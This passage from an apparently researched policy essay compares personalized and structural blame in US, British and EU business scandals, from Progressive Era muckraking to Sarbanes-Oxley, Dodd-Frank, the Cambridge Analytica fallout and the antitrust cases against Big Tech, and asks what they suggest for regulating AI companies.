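| Radical | Upton Sinclair, Charles Edward Russell | Ideological zeal | Systems, above all capitalism |

A writer's tone doesn't always show whether the target is a person or a system. Sinclair wrote angrily about a system. Tarbell was usually restrained, but less so when she wrote about one man, and Klein thinks she came close to the prosecutors there. Comparing "sensational" with "sober" coverage would therefore not test personalized against structural framing.

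Judged only by dates, each type of attack preceded a reform. Baker's articles on the railroads ran in *McClure's* while Congress debated the Hepburn Act. Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, about the Chicago meat-packing industry, came out four months before the Pure Food and Drugs Act. Phillips's series appeared five years before the Senate agreed that voters should elect senators directly.

Brandeis's articles for *Harper's Weekly* in 1913 and 1914 preceded the Clayton and FTC Acts. He accused Morgan and his partners of using "other people's money" to control companies and restrict competition between them. Much of his evidence came from the Pujo Committee, a House inquiry that had questioned Morgan in December 1912. Morgan died three months later, so the laws of 1914 could not have been aimed at him personally. The Clayton Act restricted the practices through which men like him gained control,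 including sitting on the boards of competing companies.

The Clayton Act also let courts punish directors and officers who authorized a company's criminal violation of the antitrust laws. But the 1914 laws had causes besides the money trust. The Supreme Court had decided in the Standard Oil case that the Sherman Act banned only unreasonable restraints of trade. Critics feared that judges would excuse too much, and many businesses wanted to know in advance what was legal. The FTC took over the Bureau of Corporations, which Roosevelt had strengthened during the affair of the telegrams.

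The food law is the best-documented example of how exposure and organized interests worked together. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2004) finds some truth in three explanations: that reformers wanted to protect consumers, that producers wanted to hurt their rivals, and that journalists and federal officials stirred up alarm for their own benefit. Butter makers wanted rules against margarine, and makers of straight whiskey wanted them against blends. Several bills failed in the 1890s and early 1900s because these groups could not agree, and the exposés of 1905 and 1906 helped form a coalition that could pass one. In this account, the press mainly affected when the law passed.

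*The Jungle* probably deserves less credit than it usually gets, since the Senate passed the food bill on February 21, 1906, a few days before the novel appeared as a book. Magazine articles about fraudulent medicines had been running for months. None of this coverage depended on a magnate as famous as Rockefeller, so it could blame an industry instead. The producers who lobbied for the law didn't get what they expected from it, because they couldn't control the agency that enforced it.

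### Did the magazines change votes in Congress?

An article can come before a law without changing anyone's vote. Dyck, Moss and Zingales (2008), in *Media versus Special Interests*, tried to measure the effect of muckraking magazines by comparing districts where they sold well with districts where they didn't. They argued that most voters have little reason to study regulation, because one vote hardly matters, but will learn about it from an entertaining story. If so, legislators should find it harder to side with an industry when voters are better informed.

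They collected 40 final House votes and 34 final Senate votes on domestic regulation from 1902 to 1917. These include House votes on railroad rates in 1905 and Senate votes on the trade commission and antitrust bills in 1914, but not the 1906 vote on the Hepburn Act. Using an anthology and bibliography of muckraking, they classified the issue as muckraked in 23 of the House votes and 28 of the Senate votes. They used sales of *McClure's* by town to calculate its sales in each House district, which ranged from 90 copies in part of North Dakota to more than 11,000 in one California district.

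To avoid deciding which side of each vote served the public, they asked whether members moved away from their usual positions. They scored each member's vote as the average left–right position of everyone who voted the same way. Suppose 40 Democrats, each at −0.19, and 11 Republicans, each at 0.27, vote for a bill, and 49 other Republicans, also at 0.27, vote against it. A "yes" vote scores (40 × −0.19 + 11 × 0.27) ÷ 51, or about −0.09, and a "no" vote scores 0.27. A Republican who votes yes has moved 0.36 to the left of his party.

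On muckraked issues, House members voted 0.023 further to the left of their own average than on other issues. This shift was small, about 0.07 standard deviations of the scores. Dyck and colleagues describe it as 73% of the average score, but that percentage is large because the average was only 0.032, close to zero.

The comparison between districts is more informative. For each extra thousand copies of *McClure's* in a district, its representative moved a further 0.022 to 0.024 to the left on muckraked issues, but not on others. In a district one standard deviation above the average, with about 1,200 more copies, the additional shift would be about 0.026. In the invented vote above, that would raise a member's chance of voting yes by about seven percentage points (0.026 ÷ 0.36). The effect would be smaller on votes where the two sides stood further apart, but it could still decide a close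 vote.

Dyck and colleagues admit that these figures can't separate the magazine's influence from its readers' tastes. People who already disliked the railroads may have both bought *McClure's* and elected critics of the railroads. The sales figures date from 1917, after nearly all the votes. The study also counts some votes from February 1903 as muckraked, although muckraking had only just begun. In the Senate, coverage of an issue had no measurable effect on how senators voted on it.

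Their other tests use Phillips's attack on 21 named senators in *Cosmopolitan*, then a political magazine owned by William Randolph Hearst. After 1906 those senators voted 0.085 to 0.098 further to the left on regulation than otherwise expected, about four times the average shift on muckraked issues in the House. This is the most direct evidence from the period that naming people changed what legislators did.

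The estimates are imprecise, though, and the larger one is only a little more than twice its standard error (0.098 against 0.044). Phillips chose notorious friends of business, who may have had more room to change. Targeted senators from states where *Cosmopolitan* sold well changed no more than the other targeted senators, which suggests that they reacted to the shame itself, or to pressure that did not depend on local readers. Phillips also named legislators rather than magnates, so the result supports naming the senators who block a bill but doesn't show what naming Rockefeller achieved.

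The last test concerns the Seventeenth Amendment, which let voters, rather than state legislatures, elect senators. The Senate rejected it in 1902 and passed it in 1911. That year, a senator was more likely to vote for it if more people in his state bought *Cosmopolitan*. A one-standard-deviation increase in sales raised the chance by about 10 percentage points in the simplest comparison, and by about 27 points once Dyck and colleagues controlled for region and for whether the state already let voters choose. The same sales figures did not predict votes in 1902, before Phillips wrote, which makes it less likely that these states had always favoured the change.

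Adding a few controls nearly triples the estimate, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The sales figures come from 1915, and by then *Cosmopolitan* may have sold best where people were angriest at the Senate for other reasons. Only 20 senators voted both times, so most of the evidence comes from comparing senators with their successors. Direct election was a structural reform, since it changed how every state chose its senators, and it followed a series that ridiculed 21 of them by name. But the House had voted for it five times before Phillips began the series.

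## What kind of rules followed when bankers and Enron's executives were blamed?

Two of the most important American business laws of this century followed scandals whose culprits appeared on television. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed the collapse of Enron and WorldCom. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 followed the financial crisis and a hearing at which senators questioned Goldman Sachs executives. Both laws contain some rules aimed at individuals and many more aimed at structures, and most of the main provisions existed in draft before the event that led Congress to act on each law.

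### Enron, WorldCom and Sarbanes-Oxley

Enron, an energy trader, hid its debts behind misleading accounts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Ten congressional committees eventually held more than forty hearings related to it. In April 2002 the House passed a Republican bill that would have created a new regulator for auditors. A stricter Democratic bill then stalled in the Senate because Enron no longer seemed urgent, as Romano recounts in *Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). On June 26 news broke that the telephone company WorldCom had falsified its accounts too. Less than three weeks later, the Senate passed its bill 97 to 0, and the final law differed little from it.

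Romano, a law professor who thinks most of the law's corporate governance rules were a mistake, believes Republicans came to support it because the stock market was falling, an election was four months away, and they feared that voters would think them soft on corporate crime, not because arguments about auditing persuaded them. Business was also divided, with the large companies in the Business Roundtable backing the Senate bill and the Chamber of Commerce, which has many small members, opposing it. Phil Gramm, the committee's senior Republican and an opponent of the bill, said later that "almost anything would have passed on the floor of the Senate."

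The coverage featured famous culprits but was not mainly personalized. From January to July 2002, 77% of the business stories on the main evening news programmes concerned corporate scandals, up from 11% in the same months of 2001. More than four in five of the scandal stories presented the government as the source of a solution. An analyst whom Romano cites concluded that the networks had presented the scandals as a "national and systemic problem" rather than as the misdeeds of individuals or companies. Because viewers got both culprits and a systemic explanation, the episode can't show what effect either would have had alone.

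The law's best-known rule aimed at individuals requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' accounts. An executive who wilfully makes a false certification can be imprisoned for up to 20 years. Congress passed the law that summer, but President George W. Bush had proposed certification in March, and a House committee had rejected it by 30 votes to 29 in April. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, imposed it on the largest companies the day after the WorldCom news. Executives already had to sign the annual report and were liable for knowingly filing a false one.

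Nobody had prepared the ban on company loans to executives in the same way. Executives at Enron, WorldCom and other companies had borrowed enormous sums from their employers. The Senate bill only required companies to disclose such loans. The committee's chairman, Paul Sarbanes, asked six witnesses about them, and one favoured a ban. On July 9 Bush urged company boards to stop making the loans, and three days later the Senate banned them without debate. Romano calls the ban an obvious error, because many of the loans helped executives buy shares in their companies and so gave them a stake in the companies' results. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, calls the ban "relatively toothless".

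The rules aimed at structures had a longer history. In 2000 Arthur Levitt, then chair of the SEC, tried to stop auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited, but the accounting profession defeated him. Two years later Senate Democrats put his plan into their bill. The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline auditors, and required outside auditors to check each company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent theft and false accounts.

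Senators were interested in both kinds of rule. During the main debate, 23 of them mentioned tougher criminal penalties and 21 mentioned the audit regulator. Only nine mentioned certification.

### The Goldman Sachs hearing

Financial reform was also well advanced by the time Goldman's executives testified. The House had passed a bill in December 2009, and in March 2010 the Senate Banking Committee approved a version by its chairman, Christopher Dodd, on a party-line vote. According to ForexLive's *Senate Republicans Block Motion To Formally Begin Regulatory Debate*, Dodd's bill already contained a consumer protection bureau, a process for closing failed financial firms, a council to watch for risks to the whole system, and rules for derivatives. Republicans then filibustered the bill, which meant it needed the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to go ahead. Democrats and their allies held 59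 seats.

On April 27 a subcommittee chaired by Senator Carl Levin questioned Goldman's executives for nearly 11 hours, as PBS NewsHour's *Live-blogging the Goldman Hearing* (2010) records. Culpepper told Grossmann that the bank had handed over two million emails, expecting nobody to read them. Levin's staff read them and found employees describing an investment they were selling to clients as a "shitty deal". When Levin asked the chief financial officer, David Viniar, how he felt about that, he replied that it was "very unfortunate to have on email". The following evening Republicans let debate on Dodd's bill begin.

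Culpepper and Lee argue, in a passage that Prospect quotes, that nobody in Congress changed their mind about the bill's substance and that opposing it only became politically riskier. After the hearing, a vote to block the debate looked like a vote for Goldman. Later votes support the claim that views stayed the same. Republicans stopped blocking debate, but 38 of the 41 voted against the final law when the Senate approved it in July. Democrats needed only a few Republican votes.

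It is harder to show that the hearing caused the retreat. HuffPost quoted a *New York Times* report that Republican senators attacked Goldman at the hearing and then "confidently trooped over" to the Senate floor to block the bill again. They had also won a concession from Dodd, who agreed to drop a $50 billion industry-paid fund that regulators could have used to close failing firms, according to ProgramBusiness' *GOP Ends Three-Day Filibuster on Financial Regulatory Overhaul*. Associated Press' *Congress continues debate on financial reform bill* (2010) reported that Republicans, who had called it a permanent bailout fund, credited their united stand for its removal.

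Two days before the hearing, the Republicans' chief negotiator, Richard Shelby, predicted, "I think we will get a bill," according to ThinkAdvisor's *Cloture Vote Fails in Senate on Dodd Bill* (2010). Harsch, in *Deadlock over Wall St. reform legislation ended to allow Senate floor debate*, gives two other possible causes of the Republicans' retreat. A couple of Republicans may have told their leaders they would no longer help block the debate, and Democrats were threatening to keep the Senate in session all night. He concluded that nobody might ever know "who blinked first". The hearing probably hastened a retreat that was already likely.

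Senators used Goldman to argue for rules that covered more than one bank. The next day Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, condemned Goldman's traders and executives as reckless but added that the bank "was hardly the only bad actor", according to the Congressional Record.

The hearing may have affected the law's content more than its passage. Culpepper credits it with stricter limits on proprietary trading, in which a bank bets with its own money. President Barack Obama had proposed a ban that January, but Dodd's bill gave regulators a lot of room to change it. Levin and Senator Jeff Merkley pushed for a firmer version, and the final law contains a ban with exceptions. Another provision addresses the Goldman affair almost directly by forbidding firms that assemble certain securities from betting against those securities.

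The table shows how far each rule had got before the decisive event, meaning the WorldCom news for Sarbanes-Oxley and the hearing for Dodd-Frank.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Before the decisive event | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of accounts (Sarbanes-Oxley) | Executives | Bush had proposed it, a House committee had rejected it | Still in force |
| Ban on company loans (Sarbanes-Oxley) | Executives | The Senate bill required only disclosure | Still in force |
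| Audit regulator (Sarbanes-Oxley) | Audit firms | Both parties' bills had one | New board and smaller budget in 2026 |
| Outside check of internal controls (Sarbanes-Oxley) | Companies | In the Senate bill | Small companies permanently exempt from 2010 |
| Consumer bureau (Dodd-Frank) | Lenders | In Dodd's bill | Congress cut its funding limit by almost half in 2025 |
| Recovery of bonuses paid on false accounts (Dodd-Frank) | Executives | In Dodd's bill | SEC finished the rule in 2022 |
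| Limits on proprietary trading (Dodd-Frank) | Banks | Weaker version in Dodd's bill | Most small banks exempt from 2018 |
| Ban on betting against one's own securities (Dodd-Frank) | Banks and other firms | Absent | SEC finished the rule in 2023 |

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain went further in making individuals answerable. After the financial crisis, the government prepared a bill to separate banks' high-street business from their investment banking. Then, in 2012, it emerged that traders at Barclays and other banks had manipulated Libor, a benchmark interest rate, and Parliament set up a commission on banking standards. The commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament put the remedy, a rule aimed at individuals, into the same 2013 act that separated the banks, so anger at individuals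 added to the structural reform without replacing it.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime took effect for banks in March 2016 and later spread to most of the financial sector. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and a written statement lists the manager's areas of responsibility. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can punish the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. In the Fincorp experiment, a complex corporate structure reduced blame. The regime tries to prevent this by assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong.

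There has been little enforcement. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and he kept his job. In the next notable case, in 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620. He had been chief information officer of TSB when a failed computer migration locked customers out of their accounts. The 2013 act also made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to cause a bank to fail through reckless misconduct, but nobody seems to have been charged with it.

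Few fines could mean that managers have become more careful or that they have little to fear. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, most of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour, but this is weak evidence because they were answering their own regulator. The government had also softened the regime before it took effect, dropping a rule that managers must prove they had taken reasonable steps. In July 2025 it proposed halving the regime's administrative burden.

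### Did executive certification work?

The earliest US studies of certification tested whether it gave investors new information. According to Florida State University (2007), Bruce Haslem and two colleagues found that certification didn't sway investors, because the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". Romano cites another study in which share prices rose when banks certified early, perhaps because outsiders find it hard to judge a bank's accounts. She warns that very few companies missed the deadline, which makes any effect hard to detect. Both studies concern the SEC's one-time 2002 order, and neither tests whether signing makes executives more honest.

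Companies' accounts became more cautious afterwards. *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* found that companies made fewer of the accounting adjustments that depend on managers' judgement and recognized losses sooner. Coates and Srinivasan report the same pattern, but they note that some companies changed their operations instead, for example by cutting discretionary spending to reach a profit target. They also cite a finding that the share of detected frauds that auditors uncovered rose from 6% to 24%.

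Certification may explain little of the improvement. The requirement applied to all large listed companies at once, which left no similar group for comparison, and executives may have become more careful anyway after seeing what happened to Enron's managers. The evidence is better for the structural rule, the check on internal controls, because companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares did not have to comply at first. One study compared companies just above and just below that line and found more cautious accounts above it.

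Prosecutors have had limited success with the certification offence. The first chief executive tried for false certification, Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005. The heads of Enron and WorldCom went on trial mainly under older fraud laws.

Pozner, Mohliver and Moore (2022), in *The Certification Effect of New Legislation*, studied whether 410 companies that had to correct their published accounts between 1997 and 2006 held their own executives responsible. After Sarbanes-Oxley, companies subject to all its provisions became 26% less likely to replace their chief executive following a correction, while companies exempt from the check on internal controls became 45% more likely to replace theirs. The pattern did not appear for chief financial officers, who have more direct control over the accounts.

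Pozner and colleagues think that being subject to the full law made a company look respectable, so it had less need to sacrifice its leader. If so, a structural rule displaced individual accountability, the reverse of what critics of personalized framing fear. But the checks on internal controls did not start until late 2004, more than two years into the period the researchers counted as after the law. For many of these companies, respectability would have had to come from the prospect of a check, and small companies may have changed for other reasons.

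### Which rules lasted?

In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face Dodd-Frank's strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Seventeen members of the Senate's Democratic caucus voted for the change. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, escaped some requirements as a result and failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review blamed the bank's managers and supervisors as well as the looser rules. Culpepper told Grossmann that he expects companies to gradually weaken the rules that follow a scandal.

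Coates and Srinivasan wrote in 2014 that Sarbanes-Oxley and the institutions it created had survived almost intact. One of them, the audit regulator PCAOB, has since come under much heavier pressure. In 2025 a proposal in Congress would have moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate's nonpartisan referee on procedure stopped it, as CPA Practice Advisor reported in *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate's Nonpartisan Referee*. That July the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed out the PCAOB's head, according to Ho (2026) in *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*.

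By early 2026 the SEC had replaced four of the five board members of the PCAOB, the audit regulator (Parker Poe, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, 2026). It also cut the fees that fund the PCAOB by 18.4%, to $306 million (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*, 2026). In May the SEC proposed exempting many more companies from the check on internal controls. About 81% of the domestic companies the SEC analysed would no longer need one, according to Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the plan in its current form.

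None of these changes removes the duty to certify accounts. A signature costs the government nothing, while a regulator needs a budget and a board, and a hostile administration can cut the budget and replace the board without asking Congress to repeal anything. Certification may also have survived because it bothers companies less. So how long a rule lasts is weak evidence of how much good it does.

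### Does a smaller remedy reduce support for a larger one?

A 2002 poll counts against a strong version of the diversion prediction, in which punishing a culprit satisfies the public. In early September, after Congress had passed Sarbanes-Oxley and police had arrested several executives, NBC News and the *Wall Street Journal* asked about 500 Americans whether enough had been done about corporate wrongdoing. Romano reports that 71% wanted more done and 24% thought the new law was enough. The pollsters did not ask what else people wanted, so some may have meant more arrests. Romano also suspects that passing the law helped take corporate scandals off the political agenda, which would mean that people paid less attention to the issue even if they still supported further action.

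Experiments on climate policy provide the clearest evidence that offering a small remedy can reduce support for a large one. In "Nudging out support for a carbon tax" (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein ran six experiments and found that support for a carbon tax fell when people could also support a green-energy default, which gives households renewable electricity unless they opt out. They think the default gave people false hope of solving the problem at little cost. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the default would achieve and played down the cost of the tax.

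Seth Werfel found something similar in Japan in 2017, where people who had just reported their own efforts to save energy became less supportive of a carbon tax. But in 2021 Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber concluded that focusing on personal behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it.

These findings carry over to AI only in part. The climate studies concerned ordinary households, who have a motive to prefer a painless default to a tax they would have to pay. Fining Sam Altman would also be painless for the public, so it could create the same false hope. But most people would not expect to pay much for safety tests or audits of AI companies, so they have less reason to look for an alternative. If displacement did occur, the climate results suggest countering it by explaining how little dismissing or punishing one executive would change.

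Seeing an executive go to prison could weaken the demand for rules on other companies, if anger about a scandal works as it did in a 1999 experiment. Julie Goldberg, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock showed people a video of a violent crime and then asked them to judge unrelated cases of wrongdoing. Anger at the crime made people harsher towards the unrelated wrongdoers only if they believed the criminal had escaped punishment. Anger that the company escaped legal liability may likewise explain part of the Facebook article's effect. But the experiment measured how harshly people judged individuals, not which laws they wanted.

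The timing of punishment could therefore matter as much as its severity. Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, was not convicted until 2006, four years after Sarbanes-Oxley, and hardly any senior American bankers went to prison over the 2008 crisis. In both cases, legislators acted while most of the culprits were still unpunished. After FTX collapsed, an arrest came within weeks, but no law on crypto exchanges followed. Three cases that differ in many other ways can't establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that quick punishment reduces the pressure for new rules.

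## What followed when attention settled on the heads of Big Tech?

In the spring of 2018, legislators in Washington and Brussels questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Congress passed no general privacy law afterwards, but California passed one within about three months, and the European Union (EU) later adopted two broad laws on large technology companies. Zuckerberg was the face of the scandal in all three places, so comparing them helps to show how much a named culprit affects what becomes law.

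### Zuckerberg's apology

The scandal began in 2013, when Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher, built a personality quiz as a Facebook app. About 300,000 people installed it, and Facebook's rules at the time let it collect information on tens of millions of their friends. Kogan shared this data with the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook found out from journalists in 2015, banned the app and made Kogan and Cambridge Analytica certify that they had deleted the data. In March 2018 the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and Channel 4 reported that Cambridge Analytica might have kept it.

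In *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg (2018) told two Senate committees on April 10 that Facebook had taken too narrow a view of its responsibility. "It was my mistake, and I'm sorry," he wrote. He said he had started the company and ran it, so he was responsible for what happened there. Here Zuckerberg himself personalized the explanation, which left out how Facebook's advertising business gave the company a reason to collect so much data.

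Zuckerberg's apology seems to have served him well. Vanian (2018), in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Wins Would-Be Congressional Grilling*, judged that he had won by avoiding major stumbles over five hours and appearing open to limited privacy regulation. Senators still threatened to go further. Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, said that if companies would not or could not fix these invasions of privacy, Congress would (The Washington Times, 2018). Two other Democrats introduced a bill that day to require companies to get users' consent before using their data, but it never came to a vote. Zuckerberg endorsed the Honest Ads Act, which would have made platforms disclose who paid for political advertising, but it also failed to pass in that Congress.

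Congress had no privacy bill close to passing when the scandal broke. Culpepper told Grossmann that officials in the Obama administration had worked on one, but the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, insisted on consulting closely with the technology companies. By the time the proposal reached Congress, privacy advocates thought it was too weak, and the companies wanted no law at all.

Since then, Congress came closest to passing a national privacy law in July 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House and a Californian, objected that it protected people less than the law her state had passed after Cambridge Analytica, and she never brought it to the floor. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, also opposed it.

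Zuckerberg apologized at another Senate hearing in January 2024, this time to parents who blamed social media for harm to their children. That July the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but House leaders let it lapse.

### California's ballot threat

California allows citizens who collect enough signatures to put a proposed law directly to voters. Alastair Mactaggart, a wealthy property developer with no background in politics, filed a privacy measure in 2017, months before the scandal broke. Facebook helped fund the campaign against it until the week in April 2018 when Zuckerberg testified.

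Culpepper told Grossmann that once the scandal broke, state legislators became convinced that voters would approve the measure. They preferred to pass their own law, because the legislature can amend its own laws later but usually cannot change one that voters have passed. Mactaggart agreed to withdraw his measure if they acted before the deadline for printing the ballot. Both chambers passed the California Consumer Privacy Act unanimously on June 28, 2018, and the governor signed it the same day. The act lets people find out what data a company holds about them, have it deleted and stop its sale.

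The companies began trying to weaken the law almost at once. Mactaggart responded with another ballot measure, more than 50 pages long, which 56% of voters approved in November 2020. It created a state privacy agency and, according to Culpepper, lets amendments strengthen the law but not weaken it. Some civil liberties groups disputed that the measure strengthened the law. The American Civil Liberties Union's California branches opposed it, partly because it let companies charge people more for keeping their data private.

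The technology companies then turned to other states. According to Culpepper, Amazon wrote the bill that became Virginia's privacy law and gave it to a legislator to introduce. By his count, 20 states now have privacy laws. He rates California's as by far the strongest and those of Utah and Iowa as the weakest. He thinks the companies wanted many mild laws so that California's would not become the national standard.

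The Cambridge Analytica scandal's contribution in California is uncertain, because the measure might have won without it. Mactaggart could afford to pay people to gather signatures, and he submitted many more than he needed. The scandal probably led legislators to treat a likely win as certain. The 2020 vote is harder to credit to the scandal, since it came more than two and a half years later.

### Europe had a law before it had a villain

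The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), owes its strength to an earlier scandal that did not center on a chief executive's wrongdoing. Viviane Reding, then the EU's justice commissioner, proposed the law in January 2012. By June 2013, members of the European Parliament had submitted more than 3,000 amendments. Prospect reported that Jan Philipp Albrecht, who was steering the bill through the Parliament, said 80% of them came from outside the EU, mainly from Silicon Valley companies. Culpepper told Grossmann that Google had more lobbyists on the bill than the European Commission had staff.

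Four days after Albrecht's complaint, newspapers published the first of Edward Snowden's leaks, which revealed that the US National Security Agency had been obtaining ordinary people's data through the big technology companies. Snowden was the best-known person in the story. Reding presented her bill as Europe's answer, and in March 2014 the Parliament passed it with only ten votes against. The law took effect in May 2018.

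The leaks affected the law's content as well as its progress. American officials had lobbied against a clause restricting when companies could hand Europeans' data to foreign authorities, and the Commission had dropped it before publishing the bill. The Parliament put it back after the leaks, and a version survives in the final text. But the GDPR mostly regulates companies and doesn't cover governments' national security work. The scandal produced a strong law on a related problem because Reding had a bill ready on companies but none on spying.

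When Cambridge Analytica became news, people in Washington called for the kind of law that European politicians had already passed. That law, the GDPR, was two months from taking effect. Kogan's app had collected its data years earlier, so the older rules applied, and Britain's data regulator could fine Facebook no more than £500,000.

Party leaders in the European Parliament questioned Zuckerberg that May. They asked all their questions before he answered any, so he could choose which ones to address, and several of them complained about this afterwards. Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, fined Google a total of more than €8 billion in three cases between 2017 and 2019. In December 2020 the Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), on competition, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), on online safety. In July 2022 the Parliament approved the DMA by 588 votes to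 11 and the DSA by 539 to 54.

Both laws are structure-directed, with rules that apply regardless of who runs the company. The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", which it identifies mainly by revenue or market value and number of users. It bars them, for instance, from ranking their own products above rivals', and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create and to pay for independent audits.

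Culpepper credits Vestager with using the Cambridge Analytica scandal to push these laws through. The scandal may well have helped, but the Commission proposed the laws almost three years later. By then Vestager had another reason to want new rules, because her antitrust cases had taken years and done little to loosen Google's hold on its markets. Culpepper and colleagues also point out that none of the giant technology companies is European. A European politician who restrains them therefore risks fewer jobs and donations at home than an American one.

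### The certificate that Zuckerberg must sign

American regulators could act against Facebook without a new law because it was already bound by a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In that settlement, which ended an earlier privacy case, Facebook agreed not to mislead users about who could see their data. In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook had broken the agreement and would pay $5 billion.

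The settlement also places obligations on Zuckerberg personally. He must certify every quarter that Facebook is running the privacy programme the order requires, and every year that the company is complying with the whole order. If he knowingly signs a false certificate, he risks civil and criminal penalties. The FTC's three Republican commissioners, Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), defended this as real accountability in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips*. They wrote that they had not named him as a defendant because the relief "solves concrete problems, rather than venting frustration with individuals."

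Other parts of the order limit Zuckerberg's power through the company's structure. Facebook had to set up a committee of independent directors on privacy. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote to remove members for their good-faith work on the committee, and Zuckerberg controls 61% of the votes by the higher of the two 2026 estimates. Facebook must also report any incident affecting the data of 500 or more users within 30 days and assess the privacy risks of each new product before launch.

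Two Democratic commissioners voted against the settlement. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2019) argued that the violations followed directly from behavioural advertising, which uses people's past behaviour to predict which advertisements will influence them. A company paid in this way will always want more data, and the order let Facebook decide how much to collect as long as it kept records. Chopra also objected that the settlement gave Facebook's officers and directors immunity, although they had been legally bound to comply with the 2012 order. He wanted both a more structural remedy and more personal accountability, so the two needn't compete.

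The FTC's findings also complicate Zuckerberg's testimony to senators that a change in 2014 stopped apps like Kogan's from collecting data on users' friends. Chopra recounts that Facebook let developers already on the platform, including Kogan, continue for at least another year, and let certain favoured developers continue well into 2018. Internal documents showed that apps that spent enough on advertising kept access that others lost.

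The commissioners disagreed about what a court would have ordered. The law allowed up to $42,530 per violation, so if each of the 87 million people affected by Cambridge Analytica counted as one violation, the maximum would have been about $3.7 trillion. In response, Simons and colleagues cited the case of Dish Network, a satellite television company, where the theoretical maximum was $727 billion and the judge ordered $168 million. That was 12% of Dish's profits, while Facebook's penalty was about 23% of its 2018 profit. They added that how much data companies may collect was a question for Congress. Their argument about the size of the penalty is persuasive, but they assumed that Congress would act.

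According to paNOW's *FTC fines Facebook $5B, adds oversight for privacy mishaps* (2019), some experts had thought the FTC might fine Zuckerberg personally. Shareholders later sued the directors, claiming among other things that Facebook had overpaid the FTC to protect him from being named. The two sides settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial, so no court decided whether the claim was true. If it was, the threat of naming Zuckerberg increased Facebook's penalty, and its shareholders paid for it.

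In 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had failed to comply fully with the new order and proposed to ban it from making money from the data of users under 18. Zuckerberg seems to have faced no personal penalty. Meta is still contesting the FTC's power to change the order. At a November 2026 hearing, its lawyer argued that only the court that approved the settlement has jurisdiction over it (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). The certificates may make Zuckerberg more careful, but the public can't know what he would have done without them.

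### Four chief executives and a report about markets

The House of Representatives tried a much more personalized approach to competition policy. On July 29, 2020, its antitrust subcommittee questioned Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Tim Cook of Apple and Sundar Pichai of Google together, by video, for more than five hours. Democrats confronted Zuckerberg with emails from 2012 in which he discussed buying Instagram to neutralize a competitor. The chairman, David Cicilline, a Rhode Island Democrat, called the companies' leaders "emperors of the online economy". Many Republicans focused instead on their suspicion that the companies suppressed conservative opinions.

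Cicilline's staff published their findings in October 2020, after a 16-month investigation. Their report, about 450 pages long, framed the problem structurally, describing how each company controlled a channel that other businesses had to use. It recommended separating the companies' lines of business, banning them from favouring their own products, and making it harder for them to buy rivals. Republicans did not sign it, although Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, published his own report agreeing with much of the diagnosis.

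In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved a set of bills based on these recommendations. The Senate's version of the main one, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, cleared committee by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022, and a bill on app stores did so by 20 to 2 in February. Both had Republican sponsors, but they never reached the Senate floor and expired at the end of the year. Congress did pass a law in December 2022 that gives the antitrust agencies more money by raising the fees companies pay when they report very large mergers.

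The bills were not finished while attention was on the heads of the companies. The Senate could not have voted on them until two years after the hearing. The companies used that time to argue that the bills would ruin popular services, and spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising. Some Democratic senators also feared that the main bill would make it harder for platforms to remove harmful posts, which some Republicans hoped it would do. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, never scheduled a vote.

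### The antitrust cases

The Justice Department and the FTC had both begun investigating in 2019, before the hearing, so it did not start the government's court cases either. Those cases have continued under presidents of both parties.

| Case | Filed | Result by early December 2026 | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (search) | October 2020 | Illegal monopoly, but Google keeps its Chrome browser | Both sides are appealing |
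| Meta | December 2020 | Judge found no monopoly in November 2025 | FTC is appealing |
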